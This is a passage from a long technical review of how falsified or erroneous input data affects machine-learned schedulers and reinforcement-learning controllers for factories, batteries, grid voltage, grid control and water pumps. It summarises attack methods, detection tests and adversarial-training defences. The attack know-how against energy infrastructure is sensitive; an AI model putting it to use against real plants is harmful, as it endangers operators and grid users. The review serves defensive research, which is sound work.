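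The aluminium plant can run up to 25% above or below its normal power. Because this range is symmetrical, exactly reversing a good schedule raises the bill by twice the original saving, as in the two-hour example, where the bill went from €20 below steady running to €20 above it. For the plant, the increase would be about €610,000, ignoring small efficiency losses. The mirrored forecast at 0.5 therefore added about two-thirds as much cost as a complete reversal would.

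A more flexible plant isn't necessarily riskier. Kortmann and Cramer varied the spare capacity of a generic 1-megawatt plant from 5% to 50% of its normal power, which raised its saving on correct data from 3.2% to 8.3% of the bill. With an altered forecast, the plant kept nearly the same share of that saving at every level of spare capacity. The most flexible plants had the highest bills only at rates above 0.35, because they had adapted their schedules most closely to the false prices.

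The hydrogen plant can also shut down completely, so its optimisation includes yes-or-no decisions and is no longer a linear programme. This made no clear difference to the plant's vulnerability.

### Summer and winter

Kortmann and Cramer repeated the test for every month of 2024, using the generic plant with 50% spare capacity and retraining the price network each time. Shifting production saved more in summer, and part of the saving remained even at a rate of 0.5. In winter, the same rate reduced the saving to about zero.

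They attribute this to solar power, which makes prices fall around midday in summer so regularly that the altered inputs couldn't invert the forecast. Hirth independently supports the first part of this explanation, finding that since 2024 German prices have varied most within the day when solar output was high and least on windy days. The explanation also means that the four electrolysis plants were tested, in November, in the half of the year when the alterations do more harm. Their losses over a full year would probably be a smaller share of their savings than in November.

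### When the price level matters

A forecast error that is the same in every period can become harmful if the operator lowers all forecast prices above the market's price cap to the cap. In Mukherjee and Panda's two-period example, this step made a battery miss a profitable trade. In their version for a flexible load, a plant must buy one unit of energy in either period, at true prices of 5 and 10. With a forecast of 12 and 17, the plant still buys in the cheaper first period. But after both prices are cut to the cap of 10, the periods look identical, and the optimiser may pick the second, making the plant pay twice as much.

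The fixed production target matters just as much. Suppose a plant with no such target can run or stop in any hour and earns €60 for each megawatt-hour it uses. At true prices of €40 and €80, it should run in the first hour and stop in the second. If somebody adds €100 to both forecasts, it stays off in both hours and loses the first hour's profit, even though the same error had no effect on the two-hour plant.

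*When and How Should a Power Trader Engage in Arbitrage?* (2026) studies a wind farm in western Denmark with a hydrogen plant attached. The plant runs when the forecast balancing price, which is the price for last-minute differences between planned and actual power, makes hydrogen worth producing at €2 a kilogram. The wind farm and plant together earned more than the wind farm alone until the average forecast error reached about €46 to €60 per megawatt-hour.

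The exact figure depended on how the errors were distributed. Errors concentrated in a few price spikes did less harm than random errors of the same average size in every hour. When the price is far above the value of the hydrogen, the plant should stop whether the forecast is wrong by €50 or €500. Random errors also affect hours when the price is close to the hydrogen's value, and a small error can reverse the decision in those hours.

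### Mostly a financial harm

As with a battery that trades on prices, false prices change the optimiser's objective but not the plant's physical limits. The equipment can carry out even a plan based on absurd prices, so the harm is mainly financial.

The model's constraints protect the plant only from exceeding the limits that engineers included. If they left out a limit because normal prices never pushed the plant near it, unusual prices might. The simulated plants also carried out their schedules perfectly, so the study can't show how frequent changes of power would affect real electrolysis cells.

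Many plants making the same mistake could also affect the grid. A mirrored forecast could lead the aluminium plant to draw 112.5 megawatts in an expensive hour instead of 67.5. If twenty-two plants of that size did this at once, they would add about 1,000 megawatts of demand, as much as the jump in Finnish demand in November 2023. The increase would come when power is probably already scarce.

But these plants would have bought their power in the auction the day before. The extra demand would raise the price in that hour and cause more generators to be scheduled, so it wouldn't surprise the grid operator as the Finnish heating load did. Nobody has to trade at a forecast price either, whereas people actually paid the false Finnish price. A plant that follows a false forecast loses money, so its owner has a reason to look for the error.

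### How much confidence the 90% deserves

The judgement that a change of 0.1 is hard to notice is based on people looking at graphs. Kortmann and Cramer show the altered inputs for 29 November 2024 and consider larger changes comparatively easy to spot. At 0.5, the onshore wind forecast has obvious jumps. That standard is reasonable for a plant where somebody inspects the data every morning, but if the feed goes straight into the software, a change of 0.5 might go unnoticed until the electricity bill arrives.

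A program might detect altered data better than a person. In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested automated detection of altered consumption data used in demand forecasts. The best version scored above 0.91 on every combination of three datasets and two attack methods, on a scale where 1 means catching every attack with no false alarms. Checking and repairing the data took 8 milliseconds on average. The tests didn't cover published wind and solar forecasts, so they don't show whether such a detector would catch a change of 0.1 there.

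The mirrored profile is also a simple guess at what would harm a plant. It does not reflect how full the product store is or how fast the plant can change its power. A design based on the scheduler could target the hours when a small change would cost the plant most, and Kortmann and Cramer acknowledge that more sophisticated designs might cause larger losses. However, their white-box tests assume knowledge of the forecasting network's internal parameters, which an outsider would rarely have.

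The timing of the data is another weakness. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) points out that German grid operators publish their day-ahead wind and solar forecasts at 18:00, six hours after the auction closes. Several price-forecasting studies use such forecasts anyway. Kortmann and Cramer took theirs from the same European data platform, so their network appears to use figures that a real bidder wouldn't have yet. By the time those figures are published, the prices are already known and a plant has no need to forecast them.

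A real plant would have to use weather-based forecasts available in the morning, either its own or a supplier's. It would still be exposed, but to a different feed. In 32 days of live tests, Genov and colleagues reduced the price errors of seven general-purpose forecasting models by 15 to 34% by giving them outside data on weather, demand and fuel costs. Anyone building a good price forecaster therefore has a strong reason to make it depend on such data.

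The study covers only the day-ahead market. Once the auction results are out, an operator can see if the plant has bought power for the wrong hours. According to Hirth, trading in Germany then continues from 15:00 until as little as five minutes before delivery. The two-hour plant with the reversed plan has paid €140. If later prices are still €40 and €80, it can buy an extra megawatt-hour for the first hour and sell one from the second, reducing its net cost to €100.

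Real prices move in the meantime, and the plant needs a person or software to make the trades. Still, because of this option, the simulated losses are probably too high for a company that trades actively. Kortmann and Cramer cite earlier work showing that later trading can also considerably increase the savings from flexible production. A plant that relied on those savings would depend on price forecasts throughout the day, and the study doesn't test what false forecasts would cost it in later trading.

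### Why the earlier battery results look worse

In the earlier paper *Adversarial Data in Demand Side Management*, Cramer altered the inputs to price forecasts used to schedule a chlorine plant and a grid battery. Both schedules changed more as the alterations grew, but considerable financial losses occurred mainly with the battery.

Cramer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Demand Side Management of a Grid-Scale Battery Storage*, tested a black-box attack on a 1,200-kilowatt-hour battery, using day-ahead prices for every day of 2019. The simulated attacker did not know the forecasting model or the scheduler, so they trained a substitute model to imitate the whole process, from forecasts of demand minus wind and solar output to the battery's hourly purchases and sales. The attacker then used the substitute to find input changes that would push the battery towards trading at a constant rate.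 The reasoning was that a battery earns money by varying how much it buys and sells.

Profits fell quickly and eventually became losses when the battery used either of two neural networks. On 1 July 2019, one altered forecast led the battery to charge between 6 and 7 a.m., when the price peaked.

Profit fell more slowly with LASSO regression, a simpler forecasting method. LASSO shrinks the influence of individual inputs, so its forecasts stayed close to a constant that the attacker couldn't change. But this also made profit on correct data clearly lower than with the neural networks.

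The battery's results differ from the factories' partly because a factory has to buy power with or without a forecast, and even the aluminium plant's €401,500 was less than 6% of its monthly bill. A battery can stay idle at no cost, so its whole income depends on buying and selling in the right hours. The tests also covered different attack rates. Cramer tried rates up to 1.0 on the battery and set no level at which somebody would notice the attack, whereas the factories' 90% applies at a rate of 0.1.

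The battery method also worked through the entire decision, including the scheduler, as Kortmann and Cramer later recommended for a more rigorous test. A similar method might therefore cost the factories more than the mirrored profile did. But to train the substitute, the attacker needed a record of the company's own purchases and sales, which a company would normally keep confidential. The attacker would have to intercept this data, but could do so without breaking into the company's network.

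## Controllers trained by reinforcement learning: building batteries and grid voltage

Unlike the factories' optimiser, a controller trained by reinforcement learning doesn't produce a schedule that an engineer can read before anyone acts on it, so a wrong number can affect a battery or a transformer within one calculation.

Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested such a controller on a simulated house battery. Distorting its inputs changed about 99% of its commands but barely raised the electricity the house drew from the grid. Distortions that steered the battery towards the worst possible command every hour more than tripled the electricity drawn, but anyone looking at the data would notice them. Smaller distortions that reversed charging and discharging did less harm than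 this but more than the first attack, and the amount depended heavily on whether the controller picked its commands from a fixed list.

All the experiments in this section are simulations, although some of them replay data recorded in real buildings.

### From inputs to a command

A neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes each sum through a simple curve. It does this in several layers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, give the formula for one layer, which in simplified notation is

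**h**₂ = f(W**h**₁ + **b**)

Here **h**₁ is the list of numbers coming in, W holds the weights, **b** is a list of constants, f is the curve and **h**₂ is the list passed to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights so that commands that lead to high rewards become more likely. Developers often freeze the weights before deploying the controller.

A made-up battery controller with a single layer and no curve shows what is missing from such a formula:

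command = 1.2 − 1.5 × price − 0.9 × charge

Price and charge both run from 0 to 1, and the command is a share of full power, with positive numbers for charging. At a price of 0.2 and a charge of 0.3, the command is 0.63, so the battery charges. At a price of 0.9 and a charge of 0.8, it is −0.87, so the battery discharges. Both commands are sensible. But when the price is 0 and the battery is already full, the command is 0.3, so the controller still tries to charge it. The formula has no term for the battery's capacity and doesn't account for the coming evening.

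Anyone can find that fault in a formula with three numbers. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) trained a network to control voltage. It has four hidden layers of 512 units each, with more than 780,000 weights between those layers alone. An engineer could read every weight and still not know when the controller will break a limit.

Butt, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings*, enforced the battery's charge limits outside the neural network. They trained controllers on summer data from an office building with a battery at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. When a network's command would have overcharged or over-discharged the battery, the simulator replaced it with doing nothing and imposed a penalty. The penalty taught the network to avoid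 such commands, but the battery's protection came from the replacement.

They also tried to make the best controller, a neural network, readable by fitting a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to its behaviour. One of the tree's rules was to discharge the battery when it was more than 90% charged. On the test data, the network gained €568 over the building's existing control, while the tree gained only €29. The tree could choose whether to charge, discharge or wait, but not how much to charge or discharge, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the tree behaves quite differently from the network, so an engineer who reviews only the tree could approve the network without knowing how it behaves.

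It is also hard to guess which data feeds matter. When Butt and colleagues retrained the best controller without the electricity price, its gain fell to €31. Without humidity, the gain fell to €32.50, although humidity has no direct effect on the bill. Without current demand, it rose slightly to €591. The network may have used humidity as a clue to sunshine or demand, or the results may vary a lot between training runs. Retraining without a feed also doesn't test what happens when that feed is corrupted while the controller runs.

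How much damage a bad command can do depends on what the network controls. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, review learned controllers for heating and cooling. Some only adjust the settings of a conventional control loop or choose its target temperature, while others replace the loop and operate the equipment directly. If the conventional loop is kept, a wrong input may produce a bad target, but the loop still measures the real temperature and can stay within its own limits.

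### A house battery with 31 inputs

Broda-Milian and colleagues used CityLearn, a simulator that replays data recorded in Californian homes with solar panels. Every hour, the network received 31 numbers and set how much one home's battery would charge or discharge.

| Inputs | Number | Can the battery influence them? |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature, humidity, direct and diffuse sunlight, each with forecasts for 6, 12 and 24 hours ahead | 16 | No |
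| Electricity price, with the same three forecasts | 4 | No |
| Carbon intensity of grid electricity | 1 | No |
| Household demand and solar output | 2 | No, although the house measures them itself |
| Battery charge and net electricity consumption | 2 | Yes |
| Time and date (the remaining inputs) | 6 | No |

The weather, price and carbon data come from outside feeds, while the battery's charge and the house's net consumption are internal. In most of the tests, the simulated attacker could alter both kinds of data at once, so the results don't show how much harm false outside data could do alone. For the battery with the five-day plan, by contrast, Li and colleagues assumed that the controller always knew the battery's charge.

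The main result is an index, which is the house's electricity consumption with the controller divided by its consumption with no battery. *MERLIN* (2023), an earlier CityLearn study, explains this index. A value of 0.88 means the battery cut consumption by 12%, and a value above 1 means the house used more electricity with the battery than it would have without it.

According to *CityLearn v2* (2024), this indicator counts the power drawn from the grid without subtracting the power sent back. Suppose a house without solar panels uses 1 kilowatt-hour in each of two hours. Without a battery, it draws 2 kilowatt-hours from the grid. If a lossless battery takes in 3 kilowatt-hours in the first hour and releases them in the second, the house draws 4 in the first hour and exports 2 in the second. Its index is 4 ÷ 2 = 2, although it used only 2 kilowatt-hours overall and a neighbour could use the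 2 it exported. An index of 3 therefore means that far more electricity flows through the local lines, not that two-thirds of the electricity was wasted.

Two other indices compare the average daily peak and ramping. CityLearn's documentation defines ramping as the sum of the changes in net consumption from one time step to the next, ignoring their sign.

### Ninety-nine per cent of commands

The first controller chose from 20 fixed commands, ranging from strong discharging to strong charging. The tests were white-box, meaning the attacker knew all the network's weights.

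| Alteration of the inputs | Consumption | Daily peak | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| To cause any other command, first method | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| To cause any other command, second method | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| To cause the worst command | 3.27 | 2.93 | 17.46 |

The alterations in the second and third rows changed about 99% of the commands, but the easiest command to cause is usually one close to the original. If a battery charges at 40% of full power instead of 50%, it ends up with slightly less energy, and the next command can make up for it. The share of changed commands is therefore a poor measure of harm.

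Broda-Milian and colleagues trained a second network with the reward reversed, so that it learned to raise consumption, and used it to find the worst command for each hour. To make the battery's controller follow those commands, they had to alter its input data about ten times as much as in the other tests. Temperature readings, for instance, were off by several degrees every hour.

They then tried an intermediate approach, looking for inputs that would make the battery discharge when it should charge, or charge when it should discharge, without requiring a particular command. This test also included a continuous controller, which could give any command within a range. The attacker could change each input by up to 0.05 on a scale where most inputs ran from 0 to 1.

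| Controller and aim | Consumption | Daily peak | Ramping | Hours reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, any change | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 27% |
| Continuous, reversal | 1.24 | 1.93 | 2.06 | 95.7% |
| Discrete, any change | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.16 | 4.2% |
| Discrete, reversal | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.52 | 26.1% |

With the continuous controller, the house drew 24% more from the grid than it would have without a battery, and its daily peaks nearly doubled. With the discrete controller, the battery still saved 4%, but the peaks were higher than without a battery.

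For solar output and net consumption, which used a different scale, an alteration of 0.05 could be many times larger than the reading itself. In a later test with smaller alterations, keeping every input within its normal range alone removed more than a third of the extra consumption, because without this restriction the altered data could contain impossible values such as negative sunlight. The index of 1.24 is therefore best read as a measure of the harm when nobody checks the data.

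### Why a fixed list of commands helps

Suppose a network's output depends on 31 inputs, each with a weight of 0.2 or −0.2. An attacker who knows the weights can move the output by 31 × 0.03 × 0.2 ≈ 0.19 by shifting every input by 0.03 in the most harmful direction. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel, typically moving the output by only about 0.03. Random noise is therefore a poor test of vulnerability to deliberate changes. In the house-battery simulation, random noise of up to 0.2 had no significant effect on consumption.

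A continuous controller uses the output directly. If it was going to charge at 15% of full power, a shift of −0.19 makes it discharge at 4%. A discrete controller calculates a score for each command and chooses the command with the highest score. Suppose the scores are 2.0 for charging at half power, 1.9 for charging at 40% and 1.2 for discharging at half power. An attacker who can move each score by 0.19 can close a gap of at most 0.38, which is enough to switch the command to charging at 40% but not to discharging. Small price errors leave a linear programme's solution unchanged for a similar reason.

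Broda-Milian and colleagues' first two controllers differed in their learning algorithm as well as their commands. The discrete one used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and the continuous one soft actor-critic (SAC). To separate the two effects, they trained a third controller with PPO and continuous commands. They then reduced the alterations to at most 0.03, left time and solar output untouched, made only tiny changes to net consumption and kept all values within their normal range. This table shows how much each index rose:

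| Controller | Consumption | Daily peak | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete, PPO | 0.025 | 0.060 | 0.142 |
| Continuous, PPO | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.156 |
| Continuous, SAC | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.123 |

The discrete controller was clearly more robust on consumption and peaks, but not on ramping, and its normal performance was not significantly worse. The comparison is also not perfectly controlled, because the continuous PPO controller needed 80 times as many training episodes and a different reward to perform about as well as the others.

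All three controllers started from a consumption index of roughly 0.88, so even the worst of these quieter alterations left it slightly below 1. The battery lost most of its benefit but was still no worse than having no battery. For one household, that is a modest financial loss. Endangering the grid would take many such batteries or a very large one, and the study can't show how many because CityLearn doesn't model the grid.

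### Can anyone tell that the data is false?

Broda-Milian and colleagues checked whether the subtler alterations would be noticeable. For the inputs that normally vary most, 97.6% of hour-to-hour changes stayed within the range found in the original data. Only 15.3% of the altered observations had more than one input outside that range.

The 15.3% amounts to about one hour in seven. If the range covers the smallest to the largest change in the original year, unaltered data from that year would never fall outside it, so a simple check could flag a persistent attack within a day. A new year's weather would also cause some false alarms.

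Next came a statistical test, maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two collections of observations as a whole. It uses a similarity score *k* that is 1 for two identical observations and falls towards 0 as they differ:

MMD² = average *k* within the first collection + average *k* within the second − 2 × average *k* between them

If both collections come from the same source, observations are about as similar between the collections as within them, so the result is close to zero.

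The researchers had difficulty deciding what counts as normal, because even unaltered data failed the test when they compared different months or odd and even hours. They eventually split each day's 24 hours at random into two groups of 12, and repeated this 100 times. The altered data differed from the original by less than the two groups differed from each other in any of the 100 splits, so this test could not detect the alteration.

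The same test gave the opposite result when they applied it to the size of the hourly changes. The probability that the altered and original changes came from the same distribution was 0%. For example, if the true temperature on the 0-to-1 scale goes from 0.50 to 0.51, and an attacker adds 0.03 in the first hour and subtracts 0.03 in the second, the controller receives 0.53 and then 0.48. Both values are ordinary for the season, but the temperature seems to have moved by 0.05 instead of 0.01.

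The test compared the false data with the true data for the same hours. An operator would have only past records for comparison, and these may not match current demand if, for example, a household has bought an electric car. The test also needs many observations, while an attacker might need to alter only a few hours of data to cause a peak. The test suggests what a monitoring scheme should measure, but it is weaker evidence that such a scheme would work.

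### Adversarial training and its price

The defence that researchers test most often for these controllers is adversarial training. Broda-Milian and colleagues used a version with two networks that learn in turn:

1. Freeze the controller and train an adversary to alter its inputs, within set bounds, so that its reward falls as far as possible.
2. Freeze the adversary and train the controller to earn as much reward as it can from the altered inputs.
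3. Repeat both steps.

In mathematical terms, ordinary training looks for weights θ that maximise the expected reward J(θ). Adversarial training instead looks for

max over θ of [ min over permitted alterations of J(θ, alteration) ]

so it prefers a controller with a good worst case to one with a better result on correct data.

Retraining the controller nearly eliminated the harm from the type of adversary used in training and reduced the harm from every other kind of alteration in the comparison. But the retrained controller drew more electricity in normal operation, and this loss sometimes exceeded the gain. Under the alterations that merely caused a different command, the house still consumed more with the retrained controller than with the ordinary one. Broda-Milian and colleagues therefore don't generally recommend the method against an attacker who knows the network, at least for a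 single home battery. They think it could make sense for a hydroelectric plant or a very large energy store.

The size of the changes allowed in training may explain part of this cost. The adversary could shift the price by 0.52, the battery's charge by 0.32 and the temperature by 0.16, far more than the 0.03 used in the quieter attack. When the price can be wrong by half its range, training gives a controller little reward for following it closely.

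Adversarial training worked better in black-box tests, where the attacker didn't know the controller's weights but trained an imitation on a record of its past inputs and commands. When the attacker tried to reverse charging and discharging, the defence cut the extra consumption by more than half. Black-box attacks were also weaker to begin with. They had to change the inputs by about 0.13 to wipe out the ordinary discrete controller's savings, and by about 0.05 to 0.06 to wipe out those of the continuous ones. Broda-Milian and colleagues found changes above 0.03 statistically detectable.

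### Keeping voltage in its band

In a local electricity network, voltage falls along a line when customers draw power and rises when their solar panels feed power back. Operators usually aim to keep the voltage between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value. High voltage can damage appliances, and low voltage can make motors draw more current and overheat.

Chung and Zhang trained a network to keep the voltage in this band using four kinds of actuator:

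- Solar inverters supply or absorb reactive power, which flows back and forth in each cycle of alternating current and affects the voltage.
- Capacitor banks also supply reactive power but can only be on or off.
- Tap changers adjust the voltage ratio of a transformer by up to 10% either way, in 32 small steps.
- Batteries charge or discharge.

The network chose each device's setting from a fixed list. Its reward included penalties for leaving the voltage band, for power losses and for adjusting the devices too often, but no hard limit kept the voltage within the band.

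The controller in this study received voltage readings, battery charge and the previous settings of the devices. Its own commands affect all of these, so none was strictly exogenous. Customer demand and solar output are exogenous, but they reached the controller only through their effect on voltage. The attacker altered the voltage readings by up to 0.1 times nominal, the full width of the permitted band, so a true voltage at the upper limit could appear to be at the lower limit.

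The simulation used a standard test network with 123 connection points and 20 solar plants. Each controller made hourly decisions for 50 simulated days. The table shows how many times a connection point was outside the band. One attack calculated its changes in a single step, and the other refined them over 20 steps.

| Training | Reward on correct readings | Violations, single-step attack | Violations, refined attack |
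|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −7.11 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Against single-step attack | −6.88 | 0 | 257 |
| Against refined attack | −6.73 | 0 | 0 |

In these tests, adversarial training against the refined attack removed every violation, and the reward on correct readings was slightly better than after ordinary training.

This differs from the house battery and the German wind power forecast, where adversarial training made normal results worse. One reason may be that the ordinary voltage controller was not very good. It caused 650 violations even with correct readings and learned more slowly than the other two. Chung and Zhang suggest that the altered readings made the other controllers explore more situations during training. If so, some of the benefit came from more varied training, and a better-trained ordinary controller might have narrowed the gap.

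Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, also found that adversarial training improved a controller's performance both with and without an attack. They retrained a prize-winning controller from a grid-control competition, starting from its existing weights. However, their simulated adversary disconnected power lines rather than falsifying data, so the training prepared the controller for real changes in the grid.

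The refined attack caused far more violations than the single-step attack, but it reduced the ordinary controller's reward less, to −19.96 compared with −23.34 for the single-step attack. An operator who ranked the two attacks by reward would misjudge which was more dangerous to voltage. The refined attack also made smaller changes, with 44% of its altered readings reaching the permitted maximum, compared with 92% for the single-step attack.

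The zeros in the table apply to the two attack methods used in training, which work similarly. The controller trained against the weaker method still caused 257 violations under the stronger one, so a different kind of attack might defeat the best controller too. The best controller's protection also adds wear to its devices, which it adjusted 8.7 times an hour under the single-step attack, about 40% more often than under the attack it had trained for.

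### When the load forecast is wrong

In *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (September 2026), Hu, Bao and colleagues tested customer demand, a truly exogenous input. Their controllers set the output of ten generators and reconnected lines in a simulated transmission grid with 36 substations. Wind- or solar-like generation was also exogenous, but the controllers always received its correct value.

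Hu and colleagues trained five neural networks on the true load, froze their weights, and then ran each with an uncorrected load forecast, a corrected forecast and the true load. The correction used a filter that keeps 50 estimates of the load. Every five minutes, the filter shifts all the estimates in line with the forecast, adjusts them towards new, noisy measurements and passes their average to the controller. The correction cut the typical load error at a substation from 5.2 to 3.9 megawatts.

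A complete run lasted 3,000 steps, or a little over ten days. A run ended early if the grid split apart, supply and demand no longer matched, or the energy store reached its limit. In a harder test, demand differed from the forecast by 40% more than before.

| Load data | Reward, normal | Steps with a warning, normal | Reward, harder test | Runs completed, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected forecast | 2,769 | 57.6 | 2,473 | 45 of 50 |
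| Corrected forecast | 2,859 | 44.7 | 2,751 | 48 of 50 |
| True load | 2,913 | 34.5 | 2,809 | 49 of 50 |

A warning means at least one line carried more than 80% of its limit. Under normal conditions, every run finished even with the uncorrected forecast, so the errors reduced the grid's safety margin without causing a failure. In the harder test, failures were more common and the correction made a bigger difference.

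The networks probably coped so well because most of their data was still correct. Load made up only 37 of their 187 inputs. The others included the flow on each line and the charge of the energy store, which respond to the real load regardless of the forecast. A battery controller that re-plans from the battery's measured charge has similar protection.

A simple rule that matched generation to the current load did much worse in the same simulated grid. It lasted 679 steps on average with the uncorrected forecast and 2,106 with the true load, because it let the energy store drift towards full or empty. Hu and colleagues then added an instruction to bring the store gradually back to half-full. With the true load, the revised rule completed every run and earned a reward of 2,952, slightly more than the neural networks did with the same data. An engineer can read the rule in a minute, but Hu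 and colleagues didn't test it with a wrong forecast, so its sensitivity to forecast errors is unknown.

The forecast errors in this study were random. A designed error of the same size could do more harm, by the same logic as in the 31-input example. The simulation also leaves out voltage and frequency, and its demand variations are artificial. The filter depends on independent measurements of the load, so it could move the estimate in the wrong direction if a fault or an attacker corrupted those measurements as well. Some other controllers adjust how much they rely on a forecast based on how accurate it has been.

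*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) proposes a test for software that recommends actions to grid operators. The test introduces random and designed errors into the data the software receives but leaves the simulated grid unchanged. The random errors include missing and incorrect readings and last half an hour on average, while the designed errors can be up to 10%. The test measures how often the recommendation changes, how similar the new one is to the old, and how long the grid runs before it fails. The last two measures would help to separate harmless changes from dangerous ones. The operator still decides whether to accept each recommendation, and so has a chance to stop a bad one.

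### False data during training

All these tests altered data after training had finished. In that case, the controller's next command can be right once the outside data is correct again. But false data during training can leave a fault that lasts until someone retrains the controller.

Take a battery whose charge *x*, measured from half-full, changes by exactly the amount *u* that the controller commands:

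x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

The controller uses the rule *u* = −*Kx*, and an engineer chooses *K* from recorded data to bring the battery back to half-full in one step. With correct records, *K* is 1. But suppose false records show that charging by 1 unit raises the level by only 0.4. The engineer then chooses *K* = 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5, to make up for the seemingly weak response. In reality, the charge follows

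x(t+1) = (1 − 2.5) · x(t) = −1.5 · x(t)

If the battery starts 1 unit above half-full, it is 1.5 units below after one step, then 2.25 above, then 3.4 below. The controller is unstable, meaning its own corrections make the error grow. Even though every measurement is now correct, the battery swings further each time until it reaches a limit.

Anand (2025) proved in *Stealthy Sensor Attacks Against Direct Data-Driven Controllers* that this can happen in a more general setting. An operator who has no model of a plant sends it test commands, records the response and calculates a control rule from the records. An attacker who falsifies the recorded measurements can make an unstable rule look stable. Because several rules can fit the same data, the proof shows only that the operator's calculation could produce the unstable one.

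In a second example, the aim was to raise the controller's cost rather than destabilize it. The cost rose roughly fourfold, from 61.7 to 244.5. Anand describes this as an increase of about 400%, but it is an increase of about 300%.

In both cases, the operator's alarm checked only whether the plant's response was too large for the commands it received. An operator who already knew roughly how the plant should respond could apply a stricter test. In the battery example, the operator could find out that the figure of 0.4 was wrong by charging for an hour and reading an independent meter.

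Anand's examples are small mathematical systems with three states, and the control rule is calculated directly, without reinforcement learning. The false data are measurements of the plant itself, not exogenous inputs. The result therefore shows that corrupted training data can produce an unstable controller, but not how likely this is in an energy system.

*Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (2021) found in numerical tests that small, well-chosen changes to a dataset could make a control loop unstable. *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings* (Russo, Molinari and Proutiere, 2021) applied the idea to a digital replica of a test building at KTH, a university in Stockholm. A subtle change to the training data made the building's controller perform significantly worse.

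Training records can also be wrong without any attack. Butt and colleagues filled gaps in their data by repeating the last recorded value, a common method. If a price feed fails for six hours, this method fills those hours with the last recorded price, and the controller learns from the filled-in prices as if they were real.

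## Water pumps scheduled from demand forecasts

If a demand forecast leaves a battery with too little charge, its owner can usually buy the missing electricity from the grid. A water utility whose tank runs low has to refill it with pumps that can deliver only a limited amount per hour. Forecast errors therefore affect safety more directly here, although most of the evidence again comes from simulations.

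### Filling tanks when power is cheap

Pumps lift water into a tank on high ground, and the water flows down to customers when they need it. *Economic Predictive Control with Periodic Horizon for Water Distribution Networks* (2023) describes the basic strategy of running the pumps when electricity is cheap and letting the tank supply the town when electricity is expensive. The optimiser needs a demand forecast to calculate how much water the tank must hold before the expensive hours begin.

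Lifting a cubic metre of water by 100 metres takes about 0.4 kilowatt-hours. If electricity costs €0.10 per kilowatt-hour at night and €0.20 during the day, pumping 600 cubic metres at night instead of during the day saves €24. Such savings matter because electricity, mainly for pumping, makes up roughly 80% of US water treatment and distribution costs, according to Salomons and Housh in *Practical real-time optimization for energy efficient water distribution systems operation*.

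The schedule has to respect several constraints:

- The tank must keep a minimum volume for firefighting and for supply if a pump fails.
- The water level must be high enough to maintain pressure, since each metre of height adds about 0.1 bar. Very low pressure can let dirty groundwater into leaking pipes.
- The tank must not overflow.
- Pumps have a maximum flow and should not start too often. A motor may draw several times its normal current at each start, which heats it, and a sudden change in flow sends a pressure wave through the pipes.

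Some utilities already use such systems. Scottish Water tried software from the company Suez that predicts demand up to 24 hours ahead and helps operators run their pumps. Envirotec's *Energy management system boosts utility’s energy and environmental efficiency* (2023) reports an average energy saving of 10%. That figure comes from Suez and measures energy, so it doesn't show how much money the utility saved by moving pumping to cheaper hours.

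DHI, which supplies water-modelling software, describes a pump controller that uses machine-learned demand forecasts. The company advises utilities to start with one part of the network and warns that this kind of control is harder to understand than fixed rules. The forecasting models retrain on a fixed number of recent days, so a heatwave before that period doesn't affect them. *Exploiting the flexibility potential of water distribution networks* describes a pilot project in Belgium in which the utility doesn't speculate on differences between electricity markets, because its main business is water.

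### Forty cubic metres short

Suppose a tank holds 950 cubic metres of water when the hours of expensive electricity begin, and must never hold less than 300. Forecast demand is 100 cubic metres an hour for six hours, so the utility plans to leave the pumps off and finish with 350.

| Actual demand per hour (m³) | Level after 2 hours | Level after 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100, as forecast | 750 | 350 |
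| 115 | 720 | 260 |
| 115 and 85 in turn | 750 | 350 |
| 115, with 40 m³ pumped after a check at 2 hours | 720 | 300 |

With demand at 115, the tank falls below its limit after about 5 hours and 39 minutes. But if the controller checks the level after two hours, it can detect that the tank holds 30 cubic metres less than planned. It can then correct the forecast for the remaining four hours and pump 40 cubic metres at the day tariff. That costs €3.20, only €1.60 more than pumping the same water at night.

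The pump also needs enough capacity. One that delivers 20 cubic metres an hour must start by the fourth hour, and one that delivers 10 must start immediately after the check. If either starts later, it can't keep the tank at 300, even with a perfect forecast.

Alternating errors do almost no harm because the tank adds up the hourly differences between forecast and actual demand, so they largely cancel. The forecast is off by 15 cubic metres every hour in both the second and third rows, so its average absolute error is the same in both. Independent random errors fall between these two cases. If their typical size is 15 cubic metres, the level after six hours is typically off by 15 × √6, or about 37 cubic metres. If the errors are normally distributed, the tank would finish below its limit a little less than one time in ten.

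### Better demand forecasts, safer tanks

*Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems Using Probabilistic Water Demand* (Kley-Holsteg, 2026) simulated pump schedules using records from a German supplier with a 44,000-cubic-metre tank. Each of the 100 test runs covered 36 hours. The supplier had to buy the next day's electricity by noon.

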